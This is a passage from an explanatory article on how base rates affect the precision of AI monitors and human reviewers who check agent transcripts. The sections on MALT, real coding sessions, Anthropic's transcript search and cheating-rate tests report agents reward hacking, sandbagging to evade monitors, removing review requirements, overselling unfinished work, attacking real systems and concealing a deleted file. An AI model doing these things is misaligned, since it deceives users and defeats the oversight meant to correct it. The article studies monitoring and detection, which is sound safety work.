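Analysts who saw an attack labeled harmless missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. A wrong "malicious" verdict had less effect. Analysts who saw one judged the harmless email malicious 54% of the time, compared with 48% for those without the agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Analysts may be more likely to keep investigating after a "malicious" verdict than after a "harmless" one.

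The "harmless" verdicts also prevented mistakes. Analysts who saw them correctly cleared 86% of the harmless emails with that label, compared with 65% for analysts without the agent. In each queue of 25, this meant about four fewer false alarms and 0.29 more missed attacks, or 14 fewer false alarms for each additional miss. Leaving aside the time they spent, the analysts would have done better on these emails without the verdicts if a missed attack is more than 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

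Bono concludes that companies should close the emails the agent labels harmless without showing them to analysts, because analysts mostly agree with those labels anyway. At the original sample's rate of about 12% malicious emails, Bono estimates that analysts would find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, mostly because they would read far fewer harmless emails. But analysts who saw the agent's labels still caught 54% of the attacks it had mislabeled as harmless, and under this policy nobody would catch them. When misbehavior by AI agents is rare but disastrous, catching such cases could justify the extra reading.

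A transcript without a flag resembles an email labeled harmless. If a developer asks readers to check a sample of unflagged transcripts to estimate how much the monitor misses, the readers should not know that the monitor passed them. Otherwise they may overlook the same cases the monitor missed and make it look better than it is. The developer can mix in flagged transcripts and hide the monitor's verdicts until the readers have made their own.

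### Seeded cases and other remedies

Many attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including making people wait before answering, showing them half the picture at a time, and using an eye tracker to show them which parts they hadn't looked at. Having two people search reduced the effect in one study but not in another.

Adding known cases to the queue works better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T among L-like shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Each student also did a version with 50 more displays, and after each of these the computer told them whether it had contained a T. For some students, all 50 contained a T and were scattered through the task. For others, only half contained a T, and all 50 came in one block. Both kinds of addition helped students find more of the Ts in the original 250 displays,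 and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a later experiment with eye tracking, scattered known cases raised the detection rate from 68% to 76%.

Many countries already require a similar practice at airports, where screening systems project images of fake weapons into scans of real luggage and tell the screener afterwards. The images' main purpose has been to train screeners and measure their performance, but Becker and colleagues' results suggest that they could also help screeners find real weapons.

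Seeded cases help people find only targets that resemble those cases. In another experiment, 160 students searched for two different letters. When all the seeded cases contained one letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking suggests this was because they looked earlier at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the seeded cases, not because they examined more shapes. A developer who seeds a queue only with reward hacking may therefore not help reviewers detect sabotage, and unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior are the hardest to seed.

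The students also saw many known cases, two for every real target when the known cases were scattered. These raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. Our monitor raises 5,080 flags per 100,000 transcripts at a base rate of 0.1%, and 85 of them are correct. To bring the share of real and known cases to 25%, the developer would have to add 1,580 known cases, which is 31% more reading. A smaller number might still help, and even a few would show how many cases reviewers miss.

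Other remedies also have drawbacks. When Wolfe and colleagues tested seven methods in an earlier study, only bursts of common targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, paying more for some targets than for others helped people find rare ones, but when the two conflicted, how common a target was mattered more than the reward. In another study, falsely telling people that they had missed targets led them to find more but also to raise more false alarms. Reviewers would probably stop believing such messages once they discovered that some were false.

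### When the reviewer is a language model

A language model doesn't get bored, and if it judges each transcript in a separate conversation, it has no access to the earlier ones. A run of innocent transcripts then can't make it less careful or widen its definition of misbehavior. The mix of cases can still affect its judgments through the examples in its instructions, or if the developer gives it many transcripts at once to save money.

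The examples in a prompt can shift a language model's verdicts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a model saw a few examples with verdicts, then judged material from two collections of questions about videos. It said "yes" more often when a larger share of the example verdicts were "yes" (correlations of 0.76 and 0.79). One set of examples skewed toward "yes" raised the model's acceptance rate by about 27 percentage points on one collection and 16 on the other, but a similar skew toward "no" didn't lower it by a corresponding amount. A developer who fills a monitor's instructions with examples of misbehavior might therefore get more flags, regardless of how often the monitored AI misbehaves.

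A model's decision about one item can also depend on the other items in the batch. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had five small models judge whether online comments were harmful and whether students' answers were correct, in random batches of 25. Putting the same items into new batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions, while rewording the instructions or renaming the items changed at most 8.4%. For four larger models, new batches changed 6% to 15%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem. One model classed 49% of the comments as harmful when given them one at a time, but 31% when given them in batches.

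Xie and Alanwar didn't vary how common harmful comments were, so their results don't show whether models miss rare cases or widen their definitions. But replacing a model's own earlier verdicts in a batch changed 7% to 23% of its later decisions, so a long run of "innocent" verdicts could affect the next one. *AMEL* (2026) tests this more directly by giving models 5 to 50 earlier judgments, either 90% "yes" or 90% "no," before a new item. The resulting bias didn't keep growing as the number of earlier judgments increased.

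Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, found the reverse of Levari's effect in a tiny neural network. They trained it to sort numbers into two categories, one of which became rare halfway through. On a test where that category was rare, the network found only 61% of its members, and 99% of the numbers it put in the category belonged there. It had learned from correct labels, much as people do when they get feedback, and its errors resembled theirs. But it lacked a language model's prior knowledge, so it is weak evidence about monitors.

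Telling a model that misbehavior has become rarer may not change its verdicts much. Most of the models in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) kept the large majority of their verdicts when given new information about the context. This consistency would keep a monitor's definition of misbehavior from drifting, but it could also prevent the monitor from adjusting to a real change in the base rate.

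None of these experiments varied the share of misbehavior in a stream of agent transcripts, which would be the most direct test. A developer could run this test by placing the same 100 borderline transcripts in batches with many or few clear cases of misbehavior and comparing the verdicts. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time and reusing the stored computation for the shared instructions to limit the extra computation.

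Language models also make it easier to compare different months. A company can have the same model, with the same instructions, judge January's and June's transcripts again, which would take human reviewers far too long. When the company replaces the model, it can run both versions on the same transcripts to see how much of a change in the count comes from the new model.

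## Tests of AI monitors on labelled transcripts

To measure a monitor's sensitivity and false-positive rate, researchers need to know which test transcripts contain misbehavior. They can search old transcripts for misbehavior, instruct a model to misbehave, or write examples themselves. All of these methods can yield examples that are easier or harder to catch than misbehavior in real use.

### Building a labeled dataset

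METR's MALT dataset, released in October 2025, contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. METR had started using monitors to check its evaluations of new models, but could not reliably tell how good the monitors were.

| Type of transcript | Number |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking, unprompted | 103 |
| Sandbagging and similar behavior, prompted | 1,505 |
| Innocent, checked by people | 1,014 |
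| Presumed innocent, not checked | 8,229 |

The few dozen remaining transcripts show other unprompted behavior, such as giving up early with plenty of resources left.

METR found the reward hacking by investigating odd scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit," and using an automated classifier. People then reviewed every case. The search could easily have missed a hack that produced an ordinary score and whose transcript contained none of those words, so the hacks in MALT may be easier to catch than a random sample of hacks.

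METR also looked for deliberate sandbagging but found no unprompted cases, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag without getting caught. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, which would have revealed the sandbagging to monitors. METR had a second model edit the reasoning, for example by changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task." It put the reasoning in innocent transcripts through the same procedure, so that monitors couldn't identify sandbagging just by detecting the editing. METR still considers many of the prompted examples obvious and warns that agents may be capable of subtler sandbagging.

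The unchecked transcripts are a poor test of false alarms. METR estimates that about 6% of them have the wrong label. If all of those contain misbehavior that nobody noticed, a perfect monitor would flag them and appear to have a false-positive rate of about 6%. METR reports its monitors' results only on transcripts that people checked.

### How much misbehavior do monitors catch?

METR's monitors read each transcript in pieces and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

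We can't get a useful precision figure from MALT's own mix of transcripts. Among 103 reward hacks and 1,014 innocent transcripts, about 64% of the flags would be right. Among 1,505 sandbagging transcripts and the same innocent ones, 96% would be right, even though the monitor catches a smaller share of sandbagging than of reward hacks. METR warns that these proportions don't measure how common the behavior is, since they depend on where it searched and how many prompted runs it made. If each behavior appeared in 2% of transcripts, precision would be 26% for reward hacking and 24% for sandbagging. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 public coding transcripts, so some real traffic may be close to that rate.

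The monitors missed some obvious cases. In one run, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program instead slowed the scorer's clock by a factor of 1,000. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had not manipulated any timers. During its evaluation of GPT-5, METR also found, by other means, a few obvious hacks that its monitors had missed. METR expects better prompts and more capable models to fix many of these errors.

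A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all of the reward hacking but still only around 80% of the sandbagging.

Newer models may not fully explain the improvement on reward hacking. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the work, gives a detection rate of 98% for GPT-5, which was also the best monitor in METR's original test. Differences in settings or choice of transcripts could explain part of the improvement.

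Sandbagging may be harder to catch because it often leaves no trace in the agent's output. When METR hid the agents' reasoning from the monitors, the monitors did about as well as before on reward hacking but worse on sandbagging. A more capable monitor can't find evidence that isn't in the transcript. METR suggests comparing an agent's performance across many tasks instead. Stein, Brown and colleagues likewise point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that judges reading one transcript at a time miss failures that show up only across several. Sabotage of research is also hard to recognize. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) measured the error rates of human auditors with AI assistance in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*. If those rates carried over to real use, only about 1.6% of the auditors' flags would be right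 at a base rate of 1%.

Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, which both refused to assess the transcripts. The researchers suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but wanted to stay close to METR's original. A developer has to plan for refusals, because a pipeline that treats a refusal as "no flag" will miss any misbehavior in the refused transcript.

### Catching cases or estimating how common they are

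Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case of misbehavior, because false alarms multiply as the threshold falls. But they consider the monitors extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is.

OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. A monitor with a 5% false-positive rate and a sensitivity between 80% and 98% would have that precision if 3% to 4% of transcripts contained misbehavior. If only 0.1% did, a monitor with the same false-positive rate would raise about 102,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, even with 98% sensitivity.

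Monitors are most useful for estimating prevalence when misbehavior is fairly common. In the earlier example of the Rogan-Gladen correction, testing the monitor on 1,000 transcripts known to contain no misbehavior, about as many as MALT has, left an estimate that could easily be off by 1.5 percentage points. That error hardly matters if 20% of transcripts contain reward hacking, but if only 0.5% do, the developer couldn't rule out a rate of zero, or a rate more than three times as high as the real one.

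The correction also works only if the monitor's error rates are the same in the traffic the developer wants to measure as in the test. Tests on other labeled datasets give reason to doubt this, because the same monitors do much better on some than on others.

### Why results differ between tests

*AutoMonitor-Bench* contains 1,505 examples of misbehavior, each paired with an innocent response to the same request, for a total of 3,010 responses. The pairing prevents a monitor from doing well just by flagging certain kinds of request. The misbehavior includes unsafe answers, insecure code, answers swayed by a misleading hint, and responses that exploit a loophole in how the work is checked.

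The 22 models tested as monitors missed from under 10% to about 70% of the misbehavior. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between miss rate and false alarm rate. On the line of best fit, a monitor that misses 10% of the misbehavior wrongly flags about 45% of the innocent responses, and one that misses 70% wrongly flags about 20%. If 2% of responses were misbehavior, only 4% of the first monitor's flags and 3% of the second's would be right. Several models, including GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast, did better than the line predicts.

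These results look much worse than METR's, but the tests aren't directly comparable. *AutoMonitor-Bench* tested mostly inexpensive models and asked them for a yes or no instead of a score, so it couldn't adjust a threshold to hold false alarms at 5%. It also defined misbehavior more broadly. Monitors caught safety violations most easily but often missed answers swayed by a hint, probably because the signs were spread through the reasoning instead of in one passage.

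The wording of the monitors' instructions also affected their error rates. When the researchers required monitors to quote evidence for any accusation, the monitors missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms. The researchers suggest that the requirement led monitors to over-interpret passages that were easy to quote.

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined reward-hacking examples from eleven public datasets. They tested six models on 5,021 transcripts and shorter responses from six of those datasets. The four strongest models tested on all six were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, a collection of coding-agent transcripts, than on the others, and their sensitivity was 25 to 28 points lower. MALT and TRACE contain agents' work over many steps, which monitors in real use also have to read. Quan and colleagues caution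 that length and tool use may not be the cause, because the datasets also differ in other ways, including the kinds of hacking and how people labeled them.

Real transcripts can also be much longer than those in the test, which Quan and colleagues limited to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Hall and Thompson describe METR's investigation of a 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The agents involved in the hack left about 1,300 transcripts, which were often millions of tokens long. METR had to leave much of the reading to AI models and found that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A monitor with that tendency could miss misbehavior when the agent gives an innocent explanation for it.

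Giving a monitor less to read doesn't reliably help. When Quan and colleagues removed the agents' reasoning, a small Qwen model got better at telling hacks from innocent work, but the larger Qwen 3.5 Flash got worse. In another test, a model picked out the most suspicious passages and the monitor judged only those. Qwen 3.5 Flash did nearly as well with its own selection as with the whole transcript, but much worse when the weaker GPT-5 Nano made the selection.

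Training a monitor on labeled examples can make it worse at catching other kinds of misbehavior. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, training a small model to recognize insecure code cut its miss rate on such code from 59% to zero but raised its miss rate for loophole exploitation in coding tasks from 49% to 86%. Training the model on answers swayed by hints made it miss little misbehavior of any kind, but it then flagged 64% to 93% of innocent responses, depending on the category. Quan and colleagues found less severe side effects. They trained a model six times, leaving out a different data source each time, and it improved on five of the six omitted sources but got considerably worse on the sixth.

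A developer who trains a monitor should test it on a kind of misbehavior absent from the training data. If the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, the monitor may do well by recognizing quirks of that source.

### What AUROC hides

Researchers often sum up a monitor's performance in one number, the AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen misbehaving transcript gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counting as half. A monitor that scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that always ranks misbehavior higher has an AUROC of 1. METR's best monitors had AUROCs of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve," which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold.)

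AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, because it always compares one transcript that contains misbehavior with one that doesn't. A reviewer's queue isn't balanced in this way. The example monitor from the earlier sections has an AUROC of 0.97 at every base rate, but its precision fell from 94% to 1.7% as the base rate fell from 50% to 0.1%.

AUROC also takes every threshold into account, including those that would flag too many innocent transcripts to review. Two monitors can therefore have the same AUROC but perform very differently at the thresholds a developer would use.

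Suppose monitor A scores 60% of misbehaving transcripts above every innocent one, but can't distinguish the other 40% from innocent ones. Monitor B's scores for misbehaving and innocent transcripts form two bell curves with means 1.19 standard deviations apart. Both monitors have an AUROC of 0.80.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 60% | 3% |
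| Precision at that setting, if the base rate is 0.1% | 38% | 3% |

Monitor A is far better for finding rare misbehavior with few false alarms. But if the developer had to catch 95% of the misbehavior, monitor B would be better, because it would flag 68% of innocent transcripts, compared with 88% for monitor A.

An AUROC calculated from several datasets combined can also be misleading. Suppose most of the misbehaving transcripts come from a coding dataset and most of the innocent ones from a writing dataset. A monitor that gave higher scores to anything containing code would have a high AUROC without detecting any misbehavior. Quan and colleagues therefore also calculate AUROC within each source and average the results. Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest combined AUROC, 0.962, but its within-source average of 0.943 was second to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's 0.951.

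Researchers can give developers more useful results by reporting sensitivity at several low false-positive rates, such as 5%, 1% and 0.1%, and calculating precision at several plausible base rates. They should also report results separately for each kind of misbehavior and each source of transcripts.

A monitor's threshold needs to be tested separately. When researchers report sensitivity "at a 5% false-positive rate," they have usually chosen the threshold after seeing how the monitor scored the innocent transcripts in the test. A developer has to choose a threshold in advance, and the same threshold may flag 2% or 10% of innocent transcripts in new traffic. Scores also vary between monitors. Using the same threshold for every monitor, Quan and colleagues found false-positive rates from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano, which tended to give innocent work high scores.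 If 2% of transcripts contained hacks, then even if both monitors caught every hack, 48% of Gemini's flags would be right, compared with 5% of GPT-5 Nano's.

Raising the threshold doesn't always lower the false-positive rate enough. METR found that its monitors rarely gave scores other than 0 or 10. If a monitor gives the top score to 3% of innocent transcripts, any threshold that still flags transcripts will give a false-positive rate of at least 3%. To get a lower rate, the developer would need a monitor that makes finer distinctions, or a second check on the transcripts with the top score.

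### How many innocent transcripts does a test need?

A very low false-positive rate is hard to prove with a small test. A monitor with a 0.1% rate would flag only about one of the 1,014 checked innocent transcripts in MALT, so researchers could easily see no false alarms.

Suppose a monitor flags none of them. If its true false-positive rate is f, and its errors are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms among n innocent transcripts is (1 − f)ⁿ. We can find the highest plausible value of f by setting this chance to 5%:

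highest plausible f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If a monitor raised no false alarms on the 1,014 innocent transcripts from MALT, its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. This is the 95% upper confidence limit under the rule of three, which divides three by the number of transcripts. At that rate, the monitor would flag about 3,000 of every million innocent transcripts. If it also had a sensitivity of 87%, its precision could be as low as 23% at a base rate of 0.1%, and 3% at a base rate of 0.01%.

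The table shows roughly how many innocent transcripts a developer would need to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below a given level.

| False-positive rate below | Needed with no false alarms | Needed with one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 470,000 |

The last row is the rate of one in 100,000 that Axelsson's imagined intrusion detector needed to keep most of its alarms correct.

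Even these numbers are too low if the transcripts resemble one another. MALT's tasks fall into 86 families of related tasks. A monitor may flag many innocent runs of a task if something in that task looks suspicious, and none if nothing does. In the extreme case, where all runs in a family get the same verdict, the innocent transcripts would provide at most 86 independent tests. A monitor that flagged none of them could then still have a false-positive rate of up to about 3.4%, more than ten times the earlier limit. The real limit is probably somewhere between the two, but a developer will usually learn more from adding new kinds of task than from adding further runs of the old ones.

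The number of misbehaving transcripts matters less for precision. If a monitor catches 87% of only 103 reward hacks, its true sensitivity could be from about 80% to 92%. At a base rate of 2% and a false-positive rate of 5%, precision would only vary from 25% to 27% across that range. The small sample is a bigger problem for estimating how much misbehavior the monitor misses, because the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 20%.

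Developers can check whether a monitor's false-positive rate is low by running it on a large sample of ordinary traffic and having people review only the flags. Suppose the monitor flags 40 of 30,000 transcripts and reviewers find that 30 of those flags are false. If misbehavior is rare, nearly all 30,000 transcripts are innocent, so the false-positive rate is close to 30 in 30,000, or 0.1%. Even if the reviewers misjudged some flags, the rate in that sample couldn't be much above 40 in 30,000. The same method would work on MALT's 8,229 unchecked transcripts, because reviewers would find out which flags were correct and which labels were wrong. This method can't measure sensitivity, though, because nobody would read the transcripts that the monitor didn't flag.

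## Monitors on real traffic

The makers of a labeled dataset choose how much misbehavior it contains. In real use, the share of transcripts with misbehavior can be 20 times as high in one collection of coding work as in another.

### Two collections of coding sessions

In August 2026 Transluce, which makes software for analyzing AI agents' behavior, published measurements from about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports how often monitor evasion and overselling occurred. Monitor evasion here has the narrow meaning of an agent weakening a check on its work without the user's permission. Overselling means leading the user to believe that the work was more complete or better tested than it was.

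The judge, Claude Opus 5, read each session with a set of written rules. Another Claude model drafted these rules from a description of each behavior and some annotated transcripts that the researchers gave it. The draft included a definition, a step-by-step procedure and worked examples, which the researchers edited by hand. They tried the rules on 100 random sessions, read cases the judge had marked as severe, compared its verdicts with a small set they had labeled themselves, and revised the rules several times. For every severe verdict, GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote the best case that the behavior was absent before deciding whether the verdict should stand. Where it disagreed with the judge, the researchers looked at the case and adjusted the rules again.

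A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, an agent needed a reviewer's approval to merge its code into a project's main branch. It removed the requirement, merged the code, and put the requirement back, telling the user only that it was merging. Skipping the automatic checks while saving work to a side branch was also evasion, but it was not severe, because a person could still review the code before it reached the main branch.

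| | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Even with no severe evasion found in 3,671 sessions, the true rate there could be as high as 3/3,671, or about 0.08%, by the rule of three. The published 0.0% could also be a single case rounded down, which would raise the limit to about 0.13%. The public rate is more than ten times either limit.

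Suppose the illustrative monitor from the earlier sections, with its 85% sensitivity and 5% false-positive rate, were used to detect severe evasion in both collections. About 25% of its flags on the public sessions would be correct, compared with at most about 1.4% on Transluce's own sessions, where the base rate is 0.08%. A reviewer who assumed that flags on Transluce's sessions were as reliable as those on the public sessions would greatly overestimate how many were correct.

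Transluce's judge must raise far fewer false alarms than our monitor, which would have wrongly flagged about 180 of Transluce's own sessions. The judge gave no severe verdicts in those sessions. Because any false alarm would have been included in that count, the result limits both the judge's false-positive rate and the base rate. If the judge wrongly marks at most 0.08% of innocent sessions as severe evasion, at most about four of the roughly 95 severe verdicts in the public sessions were wrong.

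But innocent public sessions may be harder to judge. Many coding sessions have no review process, so the agent has nothing to evade and a judge has little to mistake for evasion. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases in the public data, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit rules about code review. In some sessions, the user seemed to accept that the agent was skipping the usual process, so it is unclear whether the agent did anything wrong.

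That one user also makes 1.9% a poor estimate of the rate in other users' sessions. Without that user, the rate would be about 1%, if they contributed only a small share of the sessions. For a team with strict review rules, the rate could be well above 1.9%.

The judge's sensitivity is also unknown. Its rules told it not to call a case severe unless the transcript contained strong evidence, which prevents false alarms but lets some real cases through. The researchers found it especially hard to catch agents that misled by omission, for example by calling code ready to merge without having started the required review, because this meant checking the whole transcript for something that wasn't there. If the judge caught only half of the severe evasion and raised no false alarms, the true public rate would be 3.8%.

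These figures don't show why the two collections differ so much. The collections involve different people and projects, and Transluce warns that each AI model worked on a different, non-random part of the data. Transluce's staff might give clearer instructions, or do work with fewer checks to evade.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Transluce was looking for behavior that occurs in about one in 50 public sessions. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic did a much harder search for cases where Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests.

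Anthropic's first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet during such a test. The scan found three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on July 30. But Anthropic had used AI agents to search for relevant transcripts, and they missed a batch in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found the batch in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target.

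A better judge of individual transcripts wouldn't have helped, because the judge never received the missing batch. A search catches an incident only if it includes the right transcript, selects it for a closer look, and recognizes what happened in it. If a search includes 95% of the relevant transcripts, selects 98% of those, and recognizes 90% of the incidents among them, its overall sensitivity is 84%, lower than that of any single step.

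Anthropic then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts, which came from security tests, other evaluations, training and other sources. The first stage selected the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, whether or not they showed misbehavior. An agent that reads a web page for a legitimate reason leaves the same kind of trace as one that attacks a company. In the second stage, Claude's review found the four known incidents again and no others that were as severe or worse.

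The four incidents comprised seven runs, because one of them involved four separate runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, and seven in the 9.2 million selected transcripts is about one in 1.3 million. The first stage did not assess the AI's behavior, but it made serious incidents about 52 times as common in the remaining transcripts by discarding those with no sign of internet access.

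Even so, false alarms would have far outnumbered real cases at the second stage unless Claude almost never flagged an innocent transcript. Suppose it wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, a much lower rate than most of the monitors in the previous section achieved. That would produce about 9,200 false alarms for seven real runs, so only one flag in about 1,300 would be right. At five minutes per flag, a person working 40 hours a week would need 19 weeks to check them all. Without the first stage, there would have been 481,000 false alarms. For half of the flags to be right, Claude could wrongly flag only one innocent transcript in 1.3 million.

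The 0.1% figure is hypothetical. But if Claude did raise thousands of false alarms, a person or another model had to dismiss them and could have dismissed a real incident by mistake.

The search found no other serious incidents, but nobody knows how sensitive the whole search was, so it may have missed some. It did find all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, but a search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all four. The four are also an easy test, since the people running the search knew what these incidents looked like and earlier scans had already found them.

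Suppose the search had a 50% chance of catching each serious incident, independently of the others. If there had been five more incidents, the chance of missing them all would be about 3%, but if there had been only one more, the chance of missing it would be 50%. So the search probably didn't miss many incidents, but it could easily have missed one or two. The result is less reassuring for kinds of incidents that the search was bad at recognizing, because it could have missed every case for the same reason. For example, Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning would have misled one of Anthropic's newer monitors into treating a real attack as a simulation.

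Anthropic also checked whether its other safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. The classifiers that come with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. These tests are useful because they involve real misbehavior, but three cases are too few to estimate sensitivity well. Blocking two out of three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

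The base rate also depends heavily on which transcripts we count. The first scan covered 141,000 transcripts, and six of them were runs from the first three incidents. That is one in 23,500, almost 3,000 times the rate in the 481 million transcripts. When Anthropic simulated the situation in which Mythos 5 had attacked outside systems, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing about 30% of the time. A flag on an agent in that situation would very probably be right, even though the same flag would almost certainly be wrong on a randomly chosen transcript.

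A search like this is also expensive and finds incidents late. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that hardly any other developer could run one on this scale, and that Anthropic still didn't find a January incident until August. It adds that legal duties to report incidents begin only once a company knows about them. A company that doesn't search therefore has nothing to report, and its record looks the same as that of a company with no incidents.

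### How often different models cheat

The base rate also depends on which AI model does the work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of test runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

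Gray Swan measured cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the table, we apply our illustrative monitor to agents that cheat at these rates.

| Agent's model | Cheating rate | Precision | Missed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 12% | 0.1% |
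| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 42% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 60% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 97% | 21% |

A flagged run by Gemini 3.8 Flash almost certainly contains cheating, but about a fifth of its unflagged runs do too. For GPT-6.2 Astra, seven in eight flags are wrong, and nearly all unflagged runs are free of cheating.

Suppose a company splits its work equally between these two models and tells its reviewers only that 89% of all flags are correct. That figure is accurate, but it mostly reflects Gemini 3.8 Flash, which accounts for about ten times as many flags as GPT-6.2 Astra. Reviewers who applied the 89% to GPT-6.2 Astra would overestimate how often its flags are correct by a factor of about seven.

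These rates measure how often the models cheat in test scenarios, not in ordinary use. Much everyday work may offer no tempting shortcut, and an agent that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. The ranking of the models may carry over to real work better than the rates do, but even that is uncertain. The calculation also assumes that the monitor makes the same errors on every model's transcripts, although AI judges can be much better at assessing one model's work than another's.

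The rates are also imprecise. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, and that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Across that interval, our monitor's precision would range from 17% to 59%. The older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, which would give a precision of 74%. A company that upgraded from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 should therefore expect a smaller share of its flags to be right, but it couldn't tell from these tests whether most flags would still be right.

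Models from the same developer can also cheat at very different rates. Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon within a week of each other in November 2026, and Gray Swan found that Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice as often as Neon. Our monitor's precision would be 80% for Hydrogen and 60% for Neon.

Another set of tests gives a narrower range. The British government's AI Security Institute ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks and counted as cheating any action that broke the rules or went outside the task. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rates included 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. At these rates, between 63% and 74% of our monitor's flags would be right.

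Developers can't avoid this uncertainty by asking agents whether they cheated. UK AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some seemed to have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

### The same model in different situations

Estimates of how often AI models cheat can differ widely even for one set of tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits of Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises for AI models. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The paper's own audit of 22 models found it in 37.1% of successful runs. With these figures as base rates, our monitor's precision would be 5%, 37% and 91%.

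The audits covered different models and runs, and NIST's figure is for all logs while the other two are only for successes, so all three could be correct despite the gap. But a developer who took a base rate from a published audit, even one of the same tasks, could be off by a factor of a hundred.

Kouremetis also varied what the models were told. They cheated in 33.0% of runs when their instructions didn't mention cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, cut the rate to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more when given anti-cheating instructions. If the monitor's error rates stayed the same, the drop from 33.0% to 8.5% would reduce its precision from 89% to 61%. A team that rewrites its agents' instructions should therefore not rely on its earlier measurement of precision.

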